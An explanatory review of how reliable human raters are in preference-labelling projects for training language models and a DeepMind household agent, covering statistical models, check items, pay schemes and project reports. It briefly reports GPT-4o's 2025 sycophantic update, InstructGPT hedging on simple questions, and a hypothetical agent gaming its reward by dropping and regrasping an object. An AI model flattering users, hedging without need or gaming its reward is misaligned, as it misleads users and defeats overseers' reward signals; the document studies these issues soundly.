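| Episodes | Labels | Majority right, round 1 | Round 4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
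| 5 | All three agree | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 1 | Ana dissents | 64.0% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| 2 | Ben dissents | 90.0% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| 2 | Cleo dissents | 90.0% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

Ana ends at 94.7% and the other two at 72.4%, and the method overturns the majority on the disputed episode. It favors Ana because she agrees with Ben on seven episodes and with Cleo on seven, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only six. If all three make independent mistakes, the rater who agrees most often with the others is the most accurate.

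Ten episodes are far too few to estimate accuracy reliably. If Ben had also dissented on one of the five unanimous episodes, Ana's best-fitting accuracy would have been 100%.

The full model replaces the single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a rater gives each label for each true answer. This distinguishes a strict rater from a lenient one. If a project first matched raters' marks on video into a list of possible events, the matrix would also distinguish a rater who misses half the events from one who marks things that didn't happen.

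Estimating the extra detail requires more raters. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) counts seven unknowns for three raters giving pass/fail labels. Their labels can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the unknowns. Two raters leave five unknowns but give only three frequencies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to only two raters, both language models, so it needed outside information. It started the estimation from 400 human reference labels and assumed in advance that the raters were more often right than wrong.

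### When the inference fails

According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the Dawid-Skene model assumes that a rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Fatigue breaks the first assumption, but shared errors, which break the second, do more damage. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Cleo are right 70% of the time and always give the same label because they learned the same mistaken rule. The version of the model that gives each rater a single accuracy would estimate Ben and Cleo's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 66%, however much data it had.

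Hard items can lead raters to make the same errors even when they work separately, and the model has no term for difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. Later versions add one, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) cautions that it is unclear whether the data can determine a unique solution in these more complex models.

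Genuine disagreement causes a related problem. If two of three raters share a reading of "near" in the cup example, the model will estimate a low accuracy for the third. Weighting the labels by estimated accuracy would then give the minority view even less weight than a simple vote does.

Comparing raters with the majority label fails when each item has only one label, because the majority label is then the rater's own and every rater appears perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on the raw labels and use its predictions in place of the majority. A rater who guesses will disagree with the predictions more often than a rater who is usually right, provided that each has labelled enough items. This relies on the model fitting correct labels better than wrong ones. If the model memorised its training labels, its predictions would match every rater's labels. If it learned a bias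 common to most raters, those who don't share the bias would receive lower scores. Even when items have several labels, the gain may be small. Khetan and colleagues report that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that at this level practitioners see little advantage over a majority vote.

### A rater who sometimes stops paying attention

Two papers from 2025 model carelessness directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful rater picks response A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers A (73%, for example). Half of the coin tosses match the label a careful rater would have given, so this is equivalent to the flip model with ε = (1 − η)/2. A rater with η = 0.8 flips 10% of labels.

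An expert can label a sample of the same pairs to estimate η, but this takes many labels when the pairs are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the rater and the expert agree with probability (1 + cη)/2. Here c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), and pₑ is the probability that the expert prefers A. On close pairs c is small. If p and pₑ are both 73% on every pair, c is 0.21. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 60.6% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 agrees 58.5% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 5,800 expert labels.

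Real datasets mix close and clear pairs. Using preference probabilities taken from the data or from reward models, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that an inspector would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonable error level on three of four public datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. These are best-case figures, because they assume the inspector knows the true preference probabilities. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, checking several hundred of them costs so much that the company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling.

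Their alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice. A careless rater gives the same answer half the time. A careful one gives the same answer with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The expected self-agreement is:

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.02, a fully careful rater repeats 99% of their answers and a rater with η = 0.8 repeats 89%. Telling them apart would take about 60 repeated pairs, whereas using the close pairs above would take thousands of expert labels.

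Much of this advantage comes from the assumption about δ. The model treats a 73% preference as a split between people who each have a settled opinion. But each person might instead be torn and pick A with probability 73% on any given day. A careful rater would then repeat an answer only 60.6% of the time, the same rate as for agreement with the expert, and repeating items would be no better than hiring an expert. Which description fits is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks.

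The formula also assumes that a rater is either attentive for both showings of a pair or inattentive for both. If attention varies independently from one showing to the next, a rater with η = 0.8 is attentive both times on only 64% of pairs. With δ = 0, self-agreement is then 82% instead of 90%, and a project using the formula would estimate η as 0.64. This underestimates the rater's attention, which matters if the estimate affects pay. The formula also assumes the same η for every item, but raters may lose concentration late in a shift or on long answers.

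Careless raters don't necessarily answer at random. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer, or always the longer one, will give the same label when a pair is shown again. Swapping the two sides on the second showing exposes the rater who always picks the left, because their preference reverses every time, but it doesn't catch the one who always picks the longer answer. Self-consistency tests reliability, and a rater who follows a simple bad rule can pass that test more easily than one who thinks hard about each pair.

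### Check items

Check items test raters against known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for these items. Their answers must be certain, because a careful rater can "fail" an item on which people differ. They must also look like the rest of the work, because otherwise raters can make an effort only on the checks.

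One paper finds check items by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggests that experts then review the list. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the model agreed with the recorded label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. Check items chosen this way meet the requirement that their labels be certain, but they are less similar to the rest of the data because they are much easier than a typical pair.

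Easy check items catch some forms of carelessness better than others. A rater who tosses a coin on half the items will get 75% of check items right, however easy they are. Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a model in which a less committed rater sees every difference in quality as smaller than it is. The model multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number between 0 and 1. Their experiment used check items on which a reward model gave the better answer a probability above 0.9999, a gap of at least 9.2 points. A rater who perceives half of each gap would still be right on these items 99% of the time. The check items would therefore barely detect this rater, even though on a pair where a fully committed rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, this one would pick it only 62% of the time.

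Ninety people took part through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each judged nine pairs, two of which were check items. Raters who got both check items right earned a bonus of half the base payment. For half the raters, the check items looked like the other pairs. For the rest, the same two items included an instruction to choose a particular response. With the disguised items, raters who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the instructed items, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

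Both kinds of item separated better raters from worse ones. The gap was 4 points wider with the disguised items, but with 45 raters per version and seven scored pairs each, that difference could well be chance. The seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so we can learn little from the trial about close ones. And because everyone was offered a bonus, we can't tell whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

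### Paying for care

Both papers analyse pay as a game in which the company sets a payment rule and the rater then chooses how much care to take. More care takes more effort, and the company sees only the results of n checks. Under a common scheme, raters who pass enough checks earn a bonus.

More checks make the test more accurate, which lets raters work closer to the pass mark without much risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that, as a result, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. If raters instead took a fixed amount of care, comfortably above the pass mark, their chance of missing the bonus would shrink exponentially as n grew.

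Raters in the model dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it observed care directly. With a pass/fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks at the same slow rate of 1/√(n log n). If pay instead rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, so going from 25 checks to 100 cuts it by three-quarters. They prove that no payment rule can improve on that rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues object that proportional pay gives the company less control over how much care raters take.

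These results describe how fast the losses shrink but not how large they are, so they don't establish which scheme is better with 20 checks. They also depend on raters disliking risk. A rater who cared only about average earnings would respond just as well to a single check, given a suitable payment rule. The comparisons between schemes come from proofs and simulations that assume formulas for effort and the value of money, and neither paper tested the schemes against each other on working raters. In practice, raters can also raise their pay without taking more care, by guessing the expected answer on check items or by following a simple rule that makes their repeated answers match.

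The theory fits marks on video worst, because the easiest way for a careless rater to save effort is to click less, not to answer at random. A rater who skims an episode twice and marks nothing either time agrees with themselves on every second, so a bonus for self-agreement would reward skimming. Repeated episodes can still serve as a test if the project matches the marks from the two viewings instead of comparing them second by second. A check episode needs events whose timing and sign are indisputable, and it has to penalise false marks as well as missed ones, or raters could pass it by clicking constantly.

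## What large preference-collection projects report about their raters

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an OpenAI project that trained language models on people's choices between short texts. For the summarisation part, freelancers working through the company Scale read a text with four summaries and picked the best one. Scale estimated each freelancer's accuracy from check items mixed into the work, and the project discarded data from low-quality workers. Even so, a rater and one of the paper's authors chose the same summary of a Reddit post only 38% of the time (±5 points), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

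The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the trained models mostly copied. The researchers concluded that the raters had been judging a different kind of quality from the one the model was meant to learn. Much of later projects' work with raters aimed to prevent this mismatch.

### Training raters to judge like researchers

In OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers used their own judgment as the standard for a good summary, and hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. They first compared many summaries, then hired a few raters and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group.

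New raters came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. They completed paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The project kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, and later dismissed the weakest.

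The instructions listed six qualities of a summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and said raters would learn this through practice and feedback. Part of the standard was therefore unwritten, and new raters with only the instructions might have applied it differently.

Before seeing a post, raters wrote down how they interpreted each summary, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once the reader knows what the post says. They then gave their preference on a nine-point confidence scale. When calculating agreement, the researchers ignored preference strength and excluded any comparison on which either rater was indifferent.

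Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4). The margins overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Both figures come only from comparisons between two summaries written by the same model. Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between raters and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Discussing the comparisons with each other raised agreement among researchers to about 95%.

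Most comparisons had one label, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. On these, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which is close to what independent errors would produce. Two raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies about 83% accuracy if raters are equally accurate and err independently. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time, and would agree with a researcher who was also 83% accurate on 78% of comparisons. The gain doesn't show that the minority labels were errors, because the same numbers would appear if nobody made mistakes and every pair of summaries split opinion 83 to 17.

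The project also checked whether raters' standards drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same baseline model, so a change in how often raters preferred the human-written ones would have suggested drift. That rate stayed roughly constant. The check takes little effort and needs no reference labels, but it would miss a change in standards that affected both kinds of summary equally.

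### InstructGPT and its second group of raters

InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, extended OpenAI's work with human feedback from summaries to almost any request a customer might make. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. OpenAI chose them partly by how well they recognised and handled sensitive requests, and partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task with detailed instructions.

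Each rater ranked between four and nine responses to the same request. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent, because a rater who misreads one response can spoil all eight comparisons that include it. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as separate examples, so they kept the comparisons from each ranking together in training.

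Raters had to infer what the user wanted and skip requests that were very unclear. When helpfulness conflicted with other goals, the researchers put helpfulness first for the training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Labels from the two stages are therefore not interchangeable, even if the same person gave both.

The project also replaced a pass/fail question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because raters had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. The new questions were narrower, such as whether the response contains violent content or denigrates a protected group, and raters could answer them from what was on the screen.

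Instructions to raters can also teach the model unintended behavior. The researchers told raters to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspect the instruction was partly responsible, though they didn't test this by training a model without it. If they are right, checking the raters' accuracy would not have caught the problem, because the raters were following their instructions.

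OpenAI's screened raters, who produced the training data, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group hired from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). A project therefore can't assume that screened raters will be more consistent. Screening may still have been useful, because the test also selected for skill with sensitive material. And if the two groups labelled different comparisons, the second group's may have been easier.

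Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label, to save money. The researchers call this a weakness, because more labels per comparison would have helped show where their raters disagreed.

### Crowd workers

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset is a widely used public collection of crowd workers' preferences between chatbot replies. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

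Wang and colleagues looked for doubtful labels by training ten reward models on the dataset, with the examples in a different order each time. On about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the rater had rejected. In one such pair, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a full paragraph of advice.

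To test whether the scores tracked label quality, GPT-4 was used to judge a separate validation set. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly supported that label, and on 16.4% of the 500 where the scores most strongly contradicted it. Where the scores were close to neutral, agreement was 54.4%, which is close to chance.

However, the 25% isn't an error rate for the raters, because even a good reward model disagrees with many sound labels on close pairs. GPT-4 is also an imperfect check, because it may favor the same kinds of replies as the reward models do. The extreme cases, like the reply about studying, are better evidence of rater error than the overall 25%.

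Stanford's AlpacaFarm project (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) hired its raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Candidates took a qualification test of 25 comparisons on which most of the five student authors agreed. Of 34 candidates, the project kept the 16 who matched the authors on more than 70% of the comparisons.

A 25-question test measures only roughly how often a candidate agrees with the authors. Passing takes 18 matches, and someone who guesses has a 2% chance of that, so the test is good at keeping out people who aren't trying. But a rater whose long-run agreement is 66% still passes about a third of the time, and one whose long-run agreement is 80% fails one attempt in nine. The test responses also came from an older model than the main work used, so the test may have been easier or harder than the job.

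During the main work, Dubois and colleagues compared each rater's choices with GPT-4's. One rater agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, far less than the others, so they stopped working with that person and deleted the person's labels. Someone guessing at random would have about the same agreement rate, but so might someone with sincere but unusual preferences.

The guidelines asked raters to consider whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate, and then to decide by their own preference. Raters could mark either response as "better" or "slightly better", but could not choose a tie. They could use a "slightly better" option when two responses were nearly identical, but the guidelines asked them to do so as rarely as possible.

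Raters answered "slightly better" about 18% of the time, and the project merged these answers with the rest for training. If raters chose sides at random on those pairs, about 18% of the labels carried no information but counted as much as the others. The project also published the original four-way answers, so later users can treat the "slightly better" ones differently.

AlpacaFarm paid raters $0.25 per comparison, aiming for $15 an hour on the assumption that each comparison would take up to a minute. The median rater earned $21 an hour, which works out at 84 comparisons an hour, or one every 43 seconds. The raters may simply have been efficient, but paying per comparison rewards speed, unlike the hourly wage in the summarisation project.

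Individual raters agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. Raters chose the longer response 62% of the time and responses containing lists 69% of the time. If these preferences are biases, the agreement figure does not show them, because most raters share them.

*HREF* (2024), an evaluation set for instruction-following models, collected four labels for every pair of responses. Its raters, recruited through Prolific, were native English speakers from the US, the UK and Canada with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate above 99% on the site. Agreement between each rater and the others averaged 67.0%. It ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across the 11 kinds of task, although the recruitment rules were the same for all of them.

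### Raters with search engines and language models

More recent projects let raters use AI tools. Skywork AI built 40 million preference pairs from public data and trained its reward models on 26 million of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the paper's authors, checked part of this data over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

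For each pair of responses, language models first drafted a description of the task, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. Raters then decided which response was better. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they couldn't let a model make the judgment. The project prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded a pair if the rater couldn't decide.

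Liu, Zeng and colleagues later had pairs from the human-checked set relabelled in four ways, and compared the results with the original human labels.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

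Adding language models to human judgment raised agreement by six points on objective pairs, where people can often look something up, and by one point on subjective pairs. This makes sense if the models mainly help people check facts.

The comparison also favours the combined methods. The original labels came from people who had used language models and search engines, so a method that works the same way should reproduce those labels more often, whether or not the labels are right. In the last row, the examples came from the same human-checked set, so they showed the method how the original raters had decided similar cases. The 93% therefore measures how well the process can repeat its own decisions. Measuring accuracy would require an independent reference, such as labels from experts who had not worked on the project.

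### Whose judgment survives the screening

In 2019, OpenAI's raters rewarded copying, while the researchers wanted real summaries. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers and giving them feedback can correct this mismatch, but selection also removes careful raters who hold a different view.

Suppose 30% of candidates disagree with the researchers on a question of taste, such as whether a chatbot should be blunt. A qualification test has 25 comparisons, eight of which depend on that question, and the pass mark is 18. Every candidate applies their own standard correctly 90% of the time. Almost everyone who shares the researchers' taste will pass, but only about 17% of the others will. Screening therefore cuts the dissenting group from 30% of the raters to about 7%, although its members were just as careful. The remaining raters will agree with each other more, and the researchers may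 interpret this as an improvement in quality.

The InstructGPT researchers write that they aligned the model to their raters' preferences and also to their own, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. The raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and the researchers describe them as clearly unrepresentative of the people the model would affect. The researchers also suggest that the average preference may sometimes be the wrong target. For example, a project might give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text particularly affects that group.

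The Skywork protocol also narrows judgment by telling raters which qualities to look for in each pair and discarding the pairs they can't decide. Its designers acknowledge that this may lose minority preferences. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues avoid excluding anyone. They estimate each rater's reliability from the labels and give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. But raters who often depart from the consensus will still tend to count for less.

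The benefit of stricter screening is also uncertain. In the 2020 summarisation project, leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model, and including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. These raters had already passed the initial selection, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if everyone were admitted. It suggests that after a basic test of competence, the harm from losing labels may outweigh the benefit of more consistent ones.

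A project can limit the damage from screening raters by using only comparisons with a demonstrable answer, such as one where a summary reverses who did what. A wrong answer on these is evidence of carelessness. Comparisons that depend on taste can go into the shared pool, where the project can measure disagreement without dropping raters for it.

### Thumbs up from the users themselves

Companies have less control over users than over any other raters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their ideas too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

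OpenAI attributed the problem only partly to the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and the company's early assessment was that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. This was OpenAI's judgment, and it gave no comparison that isolates the thumbs data, so the size of that data's contribution is unknown.

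The usual checks on raters would have been little help here. A thumbs-up has no stated criterion, so a user who rewards flattery hasn't broken any instruction. Each conversation normally has only one user, so there is no second label to compare. And if many users enjoy being agreed with, collecting more ratings won't correct for that.

### Why the percentages do not rank the projects

| Source | Who was compared | How raters answered | Raw agreement |
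|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Rater and author | Best of several summaries | 38% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Rater and researcher | Nine-point scale, indifferent answers left out | 77% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two raters | Ranking of four to nine responses | 72.6% (screened), 77.3% (unscreened) |
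| Wang and colleagues, on Anthropic's data | Crowd worker and researcher | Choice between two replies | About 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | One rater and the majority of three others | Four options, merged into two | 66% |
| *HREF* | Each rater and the others | Choice between two responses | 67.0% |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | New labels and original human labels | Choice between two responses, undecidable pairs discarded | 87% (objective), 77% (subjective) |

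The figures in the last column can't be ranked directly because they measure different things. AlpacaFarm's 66% is how often a rater agrees with the majority, which is easier to match than a single person's choice. If all raters are equally accurate and err independently, two AlpacaFarm raters would agree only about 62% of the time, and InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement between two raters would become about 79% against a majority of three.

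Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. Raters guessing among four summaries would agree 25% of the time, so OpenAI's 38% agreement from 2019 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.17. With two options, chance agreement is 50%, so the 77% from 2020 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. Agreement is still higher in the second project, but partly because it left out comparisons on which someone was indifferent, which are likely to be the hardest.

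The type of task may affect agreement more than any of these factors. Within *HREF*, agreement varied by almost 15 percentage points between task types, slightly more than the gap between Anthropic's 63% and the 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project. A project could therefore change its agreement rate substantially by changing its mix of requests, even with the same raters. Comparing the reliability of two groups of raters would require giving both groups the same items, instructions and options.

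## Training an agent from binary progress marks on video

Raters in the text projects compared short, finished items. In DeepMind's 2022 study, raters judged five-minute recordings of an agent working in a simulated house, and no two recordings were alike. The team trained the agent on 5.1 million positive and negative marks. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes each step of the process, from the rating interface to the trained policy.

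### Setters, solvers and recordings

The house, called the Playhouse, has several rooms and hundreds of objects, which the software rearranges for each interaction, according to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022). Two players share the house and can chat by text. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. Some setters could ask for anything. Others received a prompt, such as to ask the other player to hand them something, and a restriction, such as naming objects by their colour. The setter decided when to move on to a new instruction.

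At first, people played both setter and solver, and the agent learned to copy the solver's actions, a method called behavioural cloning. People then played the setter with this agent as the solver. In a third arrangement, a second person watched the agent's view, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed back control. Raters marked recordings from all three arrangements. The recordings with two human players mostly showed good behaviour, and the takeovers showed mistakes followed by corrections. The reward model therefore trained on a wider range of behaviour than the agent could have produced alone.

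### What raters saw and marked

Raters moved the mouse left and right to scrub through a recording and clicked wherever they saw progress or regression. Scrubbing makes a five-minute episode quick to review, but a rater who scrubs fast can miss an event that lasts a second or two, such as a drop.

For the orange-duck request, the written guidance listed picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as positive events. The negative events were picking up something else, wandering into a different room, putting the duck anywhere but the shelf, saying irrelevant words and knocking over other objects. One request can therefore receive three positive marks, two of them before the duck reaches the shelf. The guidance doesn't specify exactly when to click, so one rater may click when the agent grasps the duck and another when the agent lifts it.

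Under a separate rule for speech, raters had to mark everything the solver said as positive if it was correct and relevant, and negative otherwise. For example, if the setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room, and there is, "Yes" gets a positive mark and "No" a negative one. If the setter asks for the ball in the box, the solver also gets a positive mark for asking whether to use the white or the red one.

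This rule makes speech much easier to check than movement. A program can find any utterance a rater forgot to mark, but it can't tell whether an unmarked stretch of movement was overlooked or uneventful. Raters also all judge the same list of utterances, so a project could calculate an ordinary kappa without dividing the video into seconds or matching clicks.

The project collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or 14 per episode. If every episode ran its full five minutes, they add up to about three and a half years of video. An average of 1.2 raters judged each episode, so if the total includes all raters' marks, each rater placed about 12 per episode. Rating each episode once can be the better use of a training budget, as the earlier calculation showed, but an average of 1.2 still implies about 73,000 repeat ratings. These would be plenty for measuring agreement, yet Abramson and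 colleagues report no agreement figure for the marks.

### Why compare moments within one episode

Raters can compare two language model responses when both answer the same prompt. Playhouse episodes don't come in such pairs, and Abramson and colleagues liken choosing between two of them to comparing apples with oranges. They considered having people attempt the same interaction twice from the same starting point. But a starting point is hard to restore exactly outside a simulator, and long interactions diverge even when they begin identically.

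Another option was to score each moment on its own. Earlier researchers had done this but disagreed about what the score meant. Some used it directly as the reward, while others treated it as an estimate of future reward or of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. The scale of the scores was also arbitrary.

The team instead read each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. If a rater marks the pickup as positive, the model treats the situation after the pickup as preferred to the one before it. The room, the setter and the conversation so far are the same on both sides of the mark, so the two moments differ mostly in what the agent did. However, the rater only clicked on an event, and the training method inferred preferences between many pairs of moments around it.

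### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry loss

The reward model takes in all the images and dialogue up to a given moment and outputs a score, U. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of moments from the same episode, an earlier one with score U₁ and a later one with score U₂. With σ for the logistic function, the rule outlined in the first section gives these losses, depending on the marks between the two moments:

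- Only positive marks: −ln σ(U₂ − U₁)
- Only negative marks: −ln σ(U₁ − U₂)
- No marks: C × (U₂ − U₁)²
- Marks of both signs: no loss

If there is one positive mark between the two moments, the loss is 0.69 when their scores are equal, 0.31 when the later score is 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it is 1 point lower. Three positive marks would give the same losses, because the formula uses only the sign.

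The constant C sets how strongly the model treats a stretch of video without marks as evidence that nothing changed. The penalty for such stretches appears only in the paper's appendix, and the list of training settings gives no value for C, so it is hard to tell how much harm missed marks did.

### One missed mark

Suppose the agent picks up the duck at 10 seconds, drops it at 20 and picks it up again at 30. A careful rater marks +, − and +, but a second rater misses the drop and enters only the two positive marks.

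| Pair of moments | With all three marks | Without the mark at 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s and 15 s | Score should rise | Score should rise |
| 15 s and 25 s | Score should fall | Score should stay level |
| 5 s and 25 s | Ignored | Score should rise |
| 12 s and 18 s | Score should stay level | Score should stay level |

Many other pairs change too. Take a 40-second clip with one moment in the middle of each second, which gives 780 pairs.

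| How training uses the pair | With all three marks | Without the mark at 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Score should rise | 200 | 500 |
| Score should fall | 100 | 0 |
| Score should stay level | 180 | 280 |
| Ignored | 300 | 0 |

Missing one click changes 400 of the 780 pairs, while marking the first pickup a second late, at 11 seconds instead of 10, changes only 29. A rater who always clicked late scored lower on the second-by-second kappa described earlier than one who found only half the events. For this loss, the late rater's labels are much better, so a project that screened its raters by that kappa could dismiss the wrong person.

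Across a large dataset, other raters will mark many of the drops that one rater misses. Suppose raters miss a share m of drops, and nothing in the video predicts which ones. For pairs that span only a drop, the average loss is:

(1 − m) × (−ln σ(g)) + m × C × g²

Here g is how far the score falls at the drop. The table shows the value of g with the lowest loss for two possible values of C. The last column shows what would happen if raters noticed every drop but marked the same share of them with the wrong sign.

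| Share of drops affected | Missed, C = 1 | Missed, C = 0.1 | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0 |

When C is 1, missing one drop in ten shrinks the penalty twice as much as mislabelling one in ten, but when C is 0.1, a missed mark does less harm than a wrong one. The true effect of missed marks would be larger than the table shows, because they also turn ignored pairs into positive ones.

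### From scores to a trained agent

The policy's reward at each step is the change in score:

r = U(next) − U(now)

Suppose the reward model learned from the careful rater's marks to give scores of 0 before the first pickup, 1 after it, 0 after the drop and 1 after the second pickup. The rewards are +1, −1 and +1, so the agent earns 1 in total, the same as if it had never dropped the duck. The second rater's marks fit scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the agent would earn 2. If raters often missed drops, an agent could earn more by dropping the duck and picking it up again than by holding it. Abramson and colleagues don't report seeing this behaviour.

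The team trained the reward model on artificial examples of bad behaviour as well as the raters' marks. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they created one by either swapping the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replacing the solver's words with someone else's. These examples take no rater time, and their negative labels are almost always correct. But the mismatches are crude, so they may do little to teach the model the difference between placing a duck on a shelf and nearly doing so. The paper doesn't test a version without them.

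The team also tried a model that predicted the marks directly. At each time step, it estimated the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, then sampled one of the three to give a reward of 1, −1 or 0. An agent trained this way did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than one trained on the pairwise model. The paper doesn't establish why, but timing may be one reason. A slightly late click counts as an error when a model has to predict the exact step of each click, but it barely changes the pairwise loss.

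The agent practised on recorded episodes. The software rebuilt the original room and replayed the human setter's actions while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't react, so if the agent asked which ball to use, it would get no useful answer, even though raters had marked such questions as positive. Meanwhile, the agent also kept training on recordings of people, which would have limited its drift towards strange behaviour that the reward model happened to score highly.

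### How well the agent performed

The team first tested the agent with simple scripted tasks that a program could score. In the "Position" task, the agent has to put one named object next to another. Imitation training stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. On all six scripted tasks, the agent also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

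Another agent was trained on the scripted tasks' rewards. It did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from episodes in which people had tried to challenge an agent. The agent trained on human marks did better on these scenarios than the imitation agents. For open-ended requests, training on human marks worked better than training on exact rewards from a narrow set of tasks, despite any errors in the marks.

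People gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions per live five-minute session and judged that it succeeded 89% of the time. The paper describes this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent also finished tasks faster than the imitation agent.

Finally, the team repeated the cycle on one kind of request, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, marked them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and trained again on all the data. DeepMind reports success rates of 28% for the imitation agent, 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for people.

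The second round added marks on the new agent's behaviour, which may include mistakes that the imitation agent never made. It also more than doubled the amount of data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Abramson and colleagues expect a reward model to be useful only near the behaviour it was trained on, so they think labelling has to continue as the agent changes.

### What the results leave open

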